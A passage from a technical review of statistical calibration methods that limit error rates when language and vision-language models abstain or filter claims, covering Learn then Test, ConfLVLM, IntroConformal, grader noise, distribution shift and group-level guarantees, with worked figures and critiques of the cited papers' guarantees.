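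The researchers also ran Learn then Test with 20 thresholds, the exact Binomial test and a Bonferroni correction. One version used only the final calibration set, and the other used all the graded questions available to SC-LEC. The table shows the results at a 20% target for SC-D, the better of two versions of SC-LEC. Each entry gives the share of answers kept, then the error rate among them.

| Dataset and model | LEC | SC-LEC | Tests, calibration set only | Tests, all graded questions |
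|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% | 99.9%, 16.0% | 99.9%, 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 10.4% | 92.8%, 7.8% | 99.6%, 10.3% | 99.6%, 10.3% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% | 55.9%, 16.1% | 57.7%, 16.9% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 25.6%, 14.1% | 27.9%, 15.6% |

In the first two rows, the model's overall error rate was already below 20%, so no filter was necessary. The tests detected this, whereas SC-LEC discarded many good answers. Over all 60 settings, both versions of the tests kept more answers than SC-LEC in 51. They tied with it in three, where neither method kept any answers, and kept fewer in the other six, by at most 0.25 percentage points.

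The tests did this with a guarantee better suited to a single deployment. They ensure with 95% confidence that the deployed threshold itself has a selective risk of at most 20%. SC-LEC's 95% confidence applies only to the choice of anchor. Given a good anchor, the selective risk is at most 20% on average over final calibration sets, but a particular threshold can exceed 20%. SC-LEC also needs more graded answers. On CommonsenseQA, it used 3,834 questions to certify the anchor and another 2,738 for the final calibration, while the first version of the tests needed only the 2,738.

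Part of the gap arises because the main experiments used the anchor with the largest margin, which tends to keep few answers. With the most permissive anchor that passed, SC-LEC kept nearly all answers in the first row and 53.2% in the third, close to what the tests kept. The researchers acknowledge that Learn then Test may be preferable for a fixed deployment, and that their experiments show no practical advantage for SC-LEC over it under a common guarantee.

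### A guarantee that holds only in the limit

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, released in August, address the same problem as LEC with a different method. They replace the average count at each threshold with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one, add a correction of (1 − α)/(n + 1), and choose the most permissive threshold where the result is at most 0. The selective risk, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α in the limit as the calibration set grows, provided that the share of answers kept does not shrink to zero. The theorem gives no bound for any particular n, and Lin and Dong warn against presenting it as a finite-sample guarantee.

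They tested the method on CoQA and on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Here are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA at a 15% target, over 100 random splits:

| Method | Answers kept | Error rate among them | Splits above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson bound, as in COIN | 35.4% | 12.6% | 3% |
| Lin and Dong | 42.6% | 14.5% | 14% |
| LEC | 45.8% | 14.8% | 27% |
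| Observed error rate at most 15% | 55.8% | 16.6% | 67% |

On these figures, the method is a compromise between the exact bound and LEC. It was more reliable with more calibration data. Averaged over two models, 26% of CoQA splits exceeded the target with 100 calibration questions and 12% with 1,500.

These figures should be read with caution, however, because the rule as printed can almost never return a threshold. If the most confident answer is right, the average count at the threshold that keeps only that answer is −α/n, and adding the correction makes it positive whenever α is below about 50%. The rule carries this value over to every more permissive threshold, so all of them fail. It can work only if several answers are tied for the highest confidence. At a 15% target, at least six answers would have to be tied, and all six would have to be right.

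The last two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. With about 1,000 calibration questions, LEC's condition differs from the plain one by one wrong answer among roughly 500 kept. This should hardly change the threshold, yet the reported shares of answers kept differ by ten percentage points.

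## Filtering claims that models make about images

When a vision-language model describes a photograph, it usually makes several claims, some true and some false. Discarding the whole description would also remove the true ones. A claim filter splits the description into separate claims, scores each one for how well the image supports it, and deletes those whose score is too low.

### From a description to a list of claims

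In an example from *IntroConformal*, the model LLaVA-1.5 describes an old photograph of baseball players. The system splits this description into six short claims that can each be judged alone. The filter keeps a claim if its score is at least 0.940.

| Claim | Score | True | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image is a black and white photograph | 0.972 | yes | yes |
| It shows three baseball players | 0.955 | yes | yes |
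| The players all wear baseball uniforms | 0.951 | yes | yes |
| The players stand next to each other | 0.947 | yes | yes |
| The scene captures their camaraderie and teamwork | 0.882 | no | no |
| Each player holds a bat | 0.619 | no | no |

The filter computes these scores by prompting LLaVA-1.5 itself to judge whether each claim is true and taking the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The scores rarely separate true claims from false ones this cleanly. For a picture of a pizza, the same threshold removed a correct claim about a wine glass on the table, because the claim's score of 0.927 fell below it.

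A filter can only test the claims the splitting step produces. If that step extracts only the names of objects, the filter never checks colours, numbers or positions. A caption can also name an object without claiming it is there, as in "there are no people on the beach". *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) measures how often error detectors wrongly flag such mentions.

### Three error rates for the same output

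Suppose a filter leaves four descriptions with these claims:

| Description | Claims kept | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 16 kept claims are false, so the error rate per claim is 12.5%. The average share of false claims per description is 15%, counting the empty description as zero. Half the descriptions contain at least one false claim, so the any-error rate is 50%.

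A 10% target therefore means something different in each of the main systems. ConfLVLM, introduced in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), limits the any-error rate. *IntroConformal* limits the average share of errors per description. Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition, from *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), limits the error rate per claim, which is the selective risk. Quach and colleagues also used an any-error loss when they highlighted sentences in chest X-ray reports.

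Other filters control none of these. *CLOSE* (2026) has the user choose what share of object mentions to delete, so its threshold does not guarantee any error rate among the mentions that remain. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims to limit the false discovery rate among generated tokens, under an approximate symmetry assumption. One false claim can span several tokens, so limiting the rate for tokens does not directly limit it for claims.

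### ConfLVLM: claims as hypotheses

In ConfLVLM, each hypothesis is that a single claim is true, not that a threshold is unsafe, and the filter accepts the claim if its score is above the threshold. However, the method computes no p-value for the claim and makes no correction for the number of claims. It therefore doesn't limit the probability that a particular claim is false. The guarantee comes from the calibration, which treats each description as one example:

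1. For each calibration description, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
2. Sort these values and deploy the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 400 descriptions and a 10% target, this is the 361st smallest value. At most 39 of the calibration descriptions still contain a false claim, which is also the limit under the CRC rule, since (39 + 1)/401 is just below 10%. A new description then contains a false claim with probability at most 10%, on average over calibration sets. As with TRON, there is no δ, and the rate for a particular calibration set can exceed 10%.

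Users can also set a tolerance for small errors. Li and colleagues count 3 points for an object that is not in the picture and 1 point for any other error, such as a wrong colour. With a tolerance of 2 points, a description with two wrong colours would still pass, and the method guarantees that at most 10% of descriptions exceed the tolerance.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o labelled claims about 500 photographs, and CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scored the claims. The table gives averages over 50 random splits at a 10% target with zero tolerance. The last column is calculated from the reported recall and F1 score.

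| Model | Descriptions with an error, unfiltered | Filtered | False claims deleted | Share of deleted claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 5% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues say that the error rate of LLaVA-1.5's claims fell from 87.8% to 10.0%. Their detailed results show that these are any-error rates and put the second at 10.2%. The initial error rate per claim was much lower, at about a third, judging by the results for a filter that deletes claims at random.

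The filter achieved this by deleting roughly nine claims in ten, and about two-thirds of those it deleted were true. According to *IntroConformal*, 57% of the descriptions lost every claim. An empty description counts as free of errors, so the 10.2% of descriptions with an error all come from the 43% that kept at least one claim. About 24% of the non-empty descriptions therefore contained a false claim.

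In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a bathroom with a tub, a toilet, a plant, a sink and a mirror. Filtering at the 10% target left only the claim that the bathroom looked clean and well maintained. With a 30% target and a tolerance of 2 points, the claims about the tub and the sink also remained.

Losses were also heavy for GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the four models, and about 95% of its deleted claims were true. False claims are rare in its long descriptions, and CLIP could not reliably identify them.

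Li and colleagues also tested chest X-ray reports, using one image from each of 500 patients, which avoids the dependence between images of the same patient. For MAIRA-2, a model built for radiology, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 points cut the share of empty reports by more than half, but that tolerance allows one direct contradiction of the radiologist's report. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) instead examines methods that return sets of whole reports.

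### Looking again before deleting a claim

Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition tries to avoid discarding true claims by examining the image more closely. Its basic score is the average log-probability of the claim's tokens given the image, minus the same average given a black image. If the image shows a kite, "There is a kite" should be much less probable given the black image. The system can also run the model on five overlapping crops, one from each corner and one from the centre, and use the highest score from any view, since a small kite may fill much of one crop.

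Xu and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 photographs, each paired with one claim that a particular object was present. Using one claim per image keeps the calibration examples independent, so the exact test for selective risk applies. They randomly split the claims 300 times, each time using half for calibration and half for testing, with δ = 10%.

The exact version follows the threshold-testing procedure closely. It fixes a grid of 17 thresholds, from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.5, before using the calibration scores. For each threshold, it counts the kept claims and the false ones among them, then computes the Clopper–Pearson bound at the Bonferroni level δ/17, or 0.59%. It deploys the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. At α = 10%, a threshold must keep at least 49 claims to pass, and if it keeps exactly 49, all of them must be true.

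The table gives the average share of claims kept and then the violation frequency, which is the share of splits where the error rate on the test half exceeded α.

| Filter | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no crops | 14%, 0 | 23%, 0 | 28%, 0 |
| Exact, crops for every claim | 7%, 0 | 22%, 0 | 41%, 0 |
| Exact, crops for borderline claims | 6%, 0 | 32%, 0 | 42%, 0 |
| Uncorrected scan, with crops | 32%, 0.21 | 43%, 0.11 | 52%, 0.16 |
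| Observed error rate at most α, with crops | 37%, 0.55 | 45%, 0.47 | 55%, 0.48 |
| Old threshold reused with crops | 47%, 1.00 | 60%, 1.00 | 80%, 1.00 |

The last row shows what happens if a company calibrates a threshold on the basic scores and later adds the crops without recalibrating. Taking the highest score from several views can only raise the scores of claims, including false ones, so more false claims pass the old threshold. The error rate exceeded the target in every split. If half of the 3,000 claims were false, as in the paper's balanced test sets, a filter that keeps 80% of all claims must have an error rate of at least 37.5%.

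The remedy is to calibrate on the scores that the finished system will use. In one example at the 10% target, this raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49. The system without crops discarded the claim "There is a kite" because its basic score was only 0.08. A crop that zoomed in on the kite raised the score to 1.30, which is above the new threshold.

Using crops for every claim did not help at α = 10%, because the crops also raised the scores of false claims. The third version uses crops only when the basic score falls within a band such as −1 to 1, which takes about two extra model runs per claim instead of five. The system has seven candidate bands, whose limits must be fixed numbers. If the limits came from the calibration scores, each calibration claim's final score would depend on the other claims, and the proof would no longer apply.

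Choosing among seven bands and 17 thresholds means testing 119 combinations, so each test uses level δ/119. At α = 5%, a combination needs at least 139 kept claims with no errors to pass, compared with 101 for 17 tests. This stricter requirement explains why the version with bands kept only 6% at that target, against 14% for the simpler filter. With the stricter correction, the filter without crops would have kept 4%.

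### How much the correction costs

The uncorrected scan treats every calibration score as a possible threshold and tests each at the full level δ. At α = 10%, it kept 43% of claims, while the exact filter kept 22% with the same crops. The Bonferroni correction accounts for only part of this gap. If a threshold keeps 645 of the 1,500 calibration claims (43%), an uncorrected test accepts it with up to about 54 false claims, and a test corrected for 17 thresholds accepts it with up to about 45. The correction lowers the permitted error rate among kept claims from 8.4% to 7.0%.

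The coarse grid probably matters more than the correction for multiple tests. The thresholds of 0.16 and 0.49 in the kite example lie between 0 and 0.5, where the grid has no candidates. The exact filter without crops kept 23% at α = 10% whether it corrected for 17 tests or for 119, so the stricter correction seems to have rarely changed the deployed threshold. A company could use ungraded images to place a finer grid where most scores lie, and fixed-sequence testing would let it add those thresholds without a stricter correction.

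Calibration sets much smaller than 1,500 limit how many claims any method can keep. A further test used about 500 images for each of four models, half of them for calibration. The exact filter with crops kept at most 4% of claims at α = 10% and between 4% and 25% at α = 20%.

Calibration also cannot make up for a score that carries no information. The basic score hardly distinguishes "the ball is left of the person" from the reverse, because both objects are in the picture either way. Xu and colleagues compared the claim's probability on the original image with its probability on the mirror image, which raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.574 to 0.765. Turning images upside down to test "above" and "below" did not work, and no score they tried could verify counts or colours, so the filter discarded practically all such claims.

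### Why the violation frequency is not δ

The violation frequency depends on the error rate in a finite test half, whereas δ concerns the true risk. The test error rate can exceed α by chance even when the threshold is safe. For example, if a threshold has a true risk of 9% and keeps 645 test claims, their error rate exceeds 10% about 19% of the time. Each such case counts as a violation even though the threshold's true risk is below the 10% target.

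The uncorrected scan's frequencies of 0.21, 0.11 and 0.16 therefore do not prove that it returns unsafe thresholds more than 10% of the time. Even a single valid test at the 10% level would have a violation frequency of about 0.18 if the threshold only just passed. However, no proof supports the scan, because it searches many thresholds without a correction. The reused threshold's frequency, which is near 1, is much too high for test noise to explain.

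The zeros for the exact filter show that its thresholds were conservative on this data, not that δ is zero. All 300 splits reuse the same 3,000 claims, so they cannot show how much the results would vary between new collections of images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Claims from the model's own captions

The 3,000 claims came from the researchers, but in a further test LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions for 1,563 images. A parser extracted the objects each caption mentioned, and the researchers picked one object per caption at random. Of the resulting claims, 20.6% were false. At α = 10%, the exact filter kept 34% of claims with crops and 24% without, and no split had a violation. At α = 5%, neither version kept any claims. At α = 20%, which is close to the unfiltered error rate, the filter kept 74% with crops and 75% without.

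This guarantee applies to one claim drawn at random from an image's caption, so it gives weaker protection to a reader who sees several. If a caption has five kept claims, and each has a 10% chance of being false independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that at least one is false.

### IntroConformal: 20,000 thresholds on 400 descriptions

*IntroConformal* applies Learn then Test to the average share of false claims per description. This loss is not monotone, so a correction for multiple testing is necessary. The paper uses the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality. For a single threshold with average calibration loss R̂, the upper bound on the risk is

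R̂ + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 400 and δ = 10%, the added margin is √(2.303/800), or 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes at α = 10% if its average loss is at most 4.6%.

The grid consists of all the scores in the calibration set. With at most 50 claims per description, that allows up to 400 × 50 = 20,000 thresholds. For the bound to hold at all of them together, Bonferroni replaces δ with δ/20,000, and the margin grows to √(12.206/800), or 12.4 points. The paper leaves the pass mark at 4.6% and reports the weaker guarantee that results:

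10% + 12.4% − 5.4% = 17.0%

The certified risk is therefore 17%, with 90% confidence, and not the nominal 10%. The same calculation for smaller grids gives the following:

| Thresholds tested | Margin | Certified risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 points | 10.0% |
| 20 | 8.1 points | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.7 points | 15.4% |
| 20,000 | 12.4 points | 17.0% |

With 20,000 thresholds, this method could not have certified 10%, since the margin alone is larger than that. The algorithm in the paper's appendix lowers the target in advance, from 10% to 3.0%, so that the final guarantee would be 10%. But even a threshold that leaves no false claims has an upper bound of 5.4%, so the algorithm would never return a threshold. Certifying 10% would take at least 634 descriptions, even if the filter left no false claims in any of them.

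Much of this gap comes from the choice of inequality. The relative-entropy form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 11.7% instead of 17.0% for an average loss of 4.6% on the same 400 descriptions and 20,000 thresholds. With this form, a threshold with an average loss of up to 3.5% would pass even at a true 10% target.

Taking the grid of thresholds from the calibration scores breaks the rule that hypotheses must be fixed before calibration, and the paper's proof does not cover this case. The gap is easy to close here because each threshold is the score of a claim in one description, and the other 399 descriptions are independent of it. Applying the bound to those 399, for each of the 20,000 possible claim positions, raises the certified risk by only about 0.03 points. This works because the correction already counts every position and one description has little effect on the average.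 The same argument does not apply to the scan of calibration scores by Xu and colleagues, which makes no such correction.

The paper also concludes from its guarantee that at least 83% of retained claims are true, but this does not follow, because an empty description has zero loss. If a quarter of descriptions are empty, the average share of false claims in the others could be almost 23%, and the average over all descriptions would still be within the 17% limit.

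The observed errors were well below the limit. On the photographs from the ConfLVLM experiment, an average of 5.4% of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false after filtering. *IntroConformal* removed every claim from 25% of descriptions, compared with 57% for ConfLVLM. The paper lists the 5.4% beside ConfLVLM's 10.2%, but the 10.2% is the share of descriptions with at least one false claim. On that measure, the two systems were about equal, at 9% for *IntroConformal* and 10% for ConfLVLM. Among descriptions that still had any claims, about 12% contained an error with *IntroConformal*, compared with 24% for ConfLVLM.

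The improvement probably comes mainly from the new score, which is obtained by asking the model about each claim. This score separated true claims from false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.819, compared with 0.631 for CLIP. But when LLaVA-1.5 described particular breeds of dog, species of bird and models of car, filtering with the new score removed every claim from 78% of descriptions, compared with 61% for CLIP.

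## Assumptions about data, grading and deployment

The proofs so far assume that each calibration example is drawn from the population the system will serve and that the grader's judgments are correct. No calculation on the calibration set can confirm either assumption. The proofs also bound only the average risk, which can be low even when one group of users gets poor answers.

### When the questions or the model change

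*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* notes that Learn then Test certifies one fixed combination of model, score and threshold. The guarantee therefore no longer applies when the model version, system prompt or temperature changes.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect of changing the prompt. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge only when it gave its chosen option a high enough probability. The target was an error rate of 10% among the answers given. With a threshold calibrated on the default prompt, the error rate was 7.3%. A more formal wording hardly changed it (7.8%), but a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20.3%. Recalibrating on the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to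 6.7% but cut the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%.

A company can sometimes notice such a change without grading any answers. The system answered 87% of questions with the default prompt, so the fall to 67% was a warning. But a model that becomes confidently wrong may answer as often as before, so a steady answer rate does not show that the threshold is still safe.

The users' questions can change too. In another test, Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11% and 9% when the mixture stayed the same. Qwen3-4B probably exceeded 10% by only a little in most of those trials, since its average error rate was 9.9%. The researchers defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold uses,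 which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score instead, the figures were 31% and 36%.

For the miss risk, a simple bound limits the damage from a partial change. Suppose a share ε of the new questions is of an unfamiliar kind and the rest come from the old population. Even if the filter misses on every unfamiliar question, the new risk is at most

(1 − ε) × old risk + ε

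If the old risk is 10% and 5% of questions are unfamiliar, the bound on the new risk is 14.5%. The bound is of little use after a model update, because an update can affect every question. Farzaneh and Simeone list distribution shift among the open problems for Learn then Test.

### What recalibration costs

Recalibrating for a new model requires new grades but not always new questions. If an automatic grader compares answers with reference answers, the company can run the new model on the old questions and grade the results at almost no cost. The test remains valid if the new system does not depend on the earlier calibration results, but if the company rewrote its prompt after studying the misses in those results, it needs new questions.

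When the type of question changes, the threshold must be recalibrated with new labels. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro and applied it to ARC-Challenge, an easier multiple-choice test. The threshold was too cautious, and the system answered only 29% of the ARC-Challenge questions. With thresholds calibrated only on ARC-Challenge, it answered none with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

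Repeated calibration also increases the chance of deploying an unsafe threshold at least once. A company that recalibrates every month at δ = 5% has up to a 46% chance of doing so during the year, if the calibrations are independent. To keep the chance for the whole year at or below 5%, it can run each calibration at a twelfth of that δ, or 0.42%. The minimum number of questions for a single test at α = 10% then rises from 29 to 53, and a test on 100 questions allows two misses instead of four.

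Compressing a model's weights to save memory also changes the model. Salem and colleagues found average error rates below 10% at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, but they recalibrated at each precision. Their result supports recalibrating after compression, but does not show that the old threshold would have remained safe.

### How grading errors affect the true risk

The guarantee limits how often the grader finds no admissible answer in the kept set. Let G be this graded miss risk and M the true miss risk. Let b be the probability that the grader passes at least one answer when every answer in the set is wrong. Each true miss then shows up as a graded miss with probability 1 − b, so

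G ≥ (1 − b) M, and therefore M ≤ G / (1 − b)

If G is at most 10%, the true miss risk is at most 12.5% when b is 20%, and at most 20% when b is 50%. Larger sets give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If the grader passes each wrong answer with probability at most f, b is at most f times the maximum set size. With five answers and f = 5%, b can be as high as 25%.

A company that knows b can lower the target in advance. To keep the true risk at or below 10% when b = 20%, it tests at 8%, so a single test on 100 questions allows at most three misses instead of four.

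Graders also reject right answers, which raises G. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, take both kinds of error into account. Their true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that a model judge flags, and their false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags. A true failure rate of α then corresponds to a judged rate of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

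If a judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, it will flag 12.5% of outputs when the true rate of bad outputs is α = 10%. Raising the pass mark from 10% to 12.5% to account for this is risky if the FPR estimate is wrong, because if the judge never flags a good output, a judged rate of 12.5% means a true rate of 15.6%.

Feng and colleagues estimate both rates from a small set of human labels and add a margin for the uncertainty. They describe their error control as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They also acknowledge that their normal approximation can be imprecise with very few labels or rare failures.

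Collecting more automatic grades does not remove a judge's bias. If the true failure rate is 13% and the judge detects 70% of failures with no false alarms, the measured failure rate is 9.1%. With 10,000 automatic grades, a test against a 10% failure limit that doesn't correct for the judge's errors would almost certainly accept this unsafe system.

### Evidence on automatic graders

The MiRD results showed that some grading rules are far more lenient than others. A text-overlap cut-off can accept a sentence that contradicts the reference.

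Model judges are more flexible, but their reliability depends on what they grade. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used four models' ratings of texts to build prediction sets for the ratings people would give. At 90% coverage, the sets for coherence and relevance contained between 2.8 and 4.5 ratings on average. The sets for fluency and factual consistency contained 4.5 to 5.0, nearly the whole scale. Factual consistency is the criterion that matters most for filtering false claims.

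A grader with access to evidence can be more accurate. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replace doubtful claims in long texts with vaguer ones, such as a year of birth instead of an exact date. An automatic fact-checker searches Wikipedia to decide whether each claim is right. On 500 claims that people had labelled, it had a precision of 92.2% and a recall of 90.5%. If these figures refer to the verdict "supported", 7.8% of the claims it accepted were wrong, and it rejected 9.5% of the right ones. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the measured error rate.

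Goren and colleagues then calibrated a confidence threshold on the fact-checker's verdicts and found error rates close to the target on new texts. They measured those error rates with the same fact-checker, so they could not detect any effect of its mistakes. Most of the experiments described in earlier sections have the same limitation.

Random grading errors usually make calibration more cautious. When Salem and colleagues flipped a random 5% of the calibration labels, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% flipped, the share was 8.5%. When few answers are wrong, random flips mark many more right answers as wrong than wrong answers as right, which raises the apparent error rate. For example, a true error rate of 7% looks like 11.3% after 5% of the labels are flipped. A judge whose mistakes are mainly wrong answers marked as right makes calibration less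 cautious, but this experiment did not test that case.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge's uncertainty threshold on labelled verdicts to keep the rate of wrong verdicts below a chosen level. If the judge is uncertain about an answer, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. However, b can be high even when the overall error rate is low. If 5% of verdicts are wrong and 10% of questions are true misses, the judge could be passing half of the misses. A company that uses such a judge for calibration must also have people grade the cases it leaves undecided, because dropping them would remove many difficult questions and make the filter look safer than it is.

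### Averages that hide a bad group

Suppose one group of users asks 80% of all questions and a second group asks the rest. If a filter misses on 5% of the first group's questions and 30% of the second's, its overall miss risk is 10%. If the second group's share grows to half, the overall risk rises to 17.5%. If the risk were at most 10% in each group, the overall risk would not exceed 10% whatever their shares.

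The straightforward remedy is to calibrate separately for each group. If the company wants one 95% guarantee for five groups together, it can test each at δ = 1%. Each test then allows a lower miss rate, mostly because the data are divided. At δ = 5%, a single test on 500 pooled questions accepts up to 38 misses (7.6%), while a test on one group's 100 questions accepts four (4%). Lowering δ to 1% reduces that to three (3%). A rare group also requires a large overall sample. At δ = 1%, a test needs at least 44 questions from each group, so for a group that asks 5% of all questions, a random sample would need about 880 questions.

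An exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible without further assumptions (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026, *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*). A company therefore has to decide in advance which groups to protect.

### A hierarchy of groups

To avoid leaving small groups without a threshold, Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top and difficulty levels at the bottom. The system first applies the threshold for the question's own difficulty level. If that level has no valid threshold, or the score fails it, the system applies the wider group's threshold. That threshold comes from the calibration questions left unanswered at the lower levels, since those resemble the questions it will handle.

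For ARC-Challenge, the hierarchy has five nodes, and each gets a fifth of δ = 5%. The table compares this hierarchy with a single threshold at a 10% target. A violation is a random split in which the overall error rate among the test answers exceeds 10%.

| Model | Answered, single threshold | Error rate | Violations | Answered, hierarchy | Error rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
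| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

With the single threshold, results for some groups were much worse than the overall figures. Across the models, with and without a change in the mixture, the worst-affected difficulty level exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of splits.

Most of the hierarchy's advantage comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to answer the same share of questions as the hierarchy, the worst difficulty level exceeded 10% in 1% of splits for Qwen3-4B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as with the hierarchy. They acknowledge this, but point out that a company using a single threshold would not know in advance what share of questions it could safely answer.

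The formal guarantee has three weaknesses. The method tries 100 thresholds at each of the five nodes and deploys the largest that passes, but it corrects only for the number of nodes. Because the selective risk can rise and fall as the threshold changes, this search needs a fixed testing order or a further correction. The proof also requires separate data for each level, whereas the tested version uses the same data for all of them. In a two-level test, using separate data reduced the share of questions answered by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points. Finally, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions answered at a node, so a hard question answered through the top-level threshold has no guarantee of its own.

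No arrangement of groups helps if the model is too weak. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were wrong on more than 56% of questions, and the system answered no questions at the 10% target.

### Thresholds that vary with the question

Ye and colleagues, who presented their method at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, replace separate group thresholds with a formula that sets the threshold from features of the question. Lower scores are better in their system, and it works as follows:

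1. For each calibration question, find the best score among the right answers. The threshold must be at least this high to avoid a miss.
2. Fit a formula that predicts, from the question's features, a value high enough for a share 1 − α of similar questions. One such feature is the average score of the sampled answers.
3. For a new question, compute the threshold from the formula, with a correction for the new question's unknown outcome, and keep every sample that scores at or below it.

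If the features indicate whether a question belongs to a group, the miss risk within that group is at most α on average over calibration sets. With a smooth feature such as the average score, the guarantee covers certain weighted averages over questions, not each difficulty level separately.

On TriviaQA with a 25% target, a single threshold kept a right answer for 74.9% of questions overall but only 56.7% in the worse of two groups. The high-confidence version of the new method raised the worse group's figure to 74.6%, with 1.32 answers per question instead of 1.08. For Qwen2-VL-7B's photograph captions, with a 3% target, the worst group's figure rose from 85.2% to 95.2%.

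A simpler rule sometimes did nearly as well as the new method. On the GSM8K maths problems with a 5% target, keeping only the top-ranked answer succeeded on 96.4% of problems overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The basic version of the new method kept 2.35 answers on average and succeeded on 94.8% of problems overall and 88.5% in the worst group.

The high-confidence version lowers the target by a margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows. Its theorem requires smoothly distributed scores and guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, a limit on the overall miss risk but not on the miss risk for each group.

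### Combining a few human grades with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference reduces the need for human grades without trusting the automatic ones. People grade a small random sample of questions, and a model judge grades the same sample and a much larger one. The estimated risk is

judge's miss rate on the large sample + (human miss rate − judge's miss rate) on the small sample

Suppose the judge finds misses on 6% of 10,000 questions. On 200 other questions, people find 18 misses (9%) and the judge finds 12 (6%). The estimated miss rate is the judge's 6% on the large sample plus the 3-point difference on the small one, or 9%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the judge's expected miss rate is the same in both samples and cancels out.

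To test a threshold, Farzaneh and Simeone pair each human-graded question with its own batch of judge-graded ones and apply the formula to each pair. The results lie between −1 and 2, which rules out the Binomial test but not the betting test, provided the maximum stake is reduced. They compute an e-value for each threshold and then apply the usual correction for multiple testing.

A poor judge makes the estimate noisier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that with unlimited automatic grades and little overall bias, the variance is roughly the rate at which the judge and the humans disagree, divided by the number of human grades. With human grades alone, the numerator is R(1 − R), which is 9% for a risk R of 10%. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time has a numerator of 10%, so giving its grades full weight doesn't reduce the variance.

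In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) solve this by multiplying the judge's contributions by a weight between 0 and 1. The method starts with many candidate weights and gradually shifts towards those that have produced the most evidence. The table uses their example with a true risk of 10%. Its variances follow from the formula for unlimited automatic grades and are shown as percentages of the variance with human grades alone.

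| Judge agrees with humans | Variance at full weight | Variance at the best weight | Weight the method favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 10% | about 0.9 |
| 90% | 104% | 61% | about 0.5 |
| 70% | 269% | 94% | about 0 |

Park and colleagues used the adaptive method to choose the most compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B whose performance on TriviaQA fell by at most 10%. The method's choices stayed within this limit, while choices based on a judge alone exceeded it, by more when the judge was worse. They also prove that, for small enough δ and under some technical conditions, the method needs no more human grades on average than testing with human grades alone.

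In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered tests usually detected safe models more often than their own method, especially with poor judges, though their method shows which kind of error the judge makes. Their method can also be worse than using the human labels alone. By their formula, with a 10% target and a true failure rate of 5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures is worth using if it wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, but not if it flags 5%.

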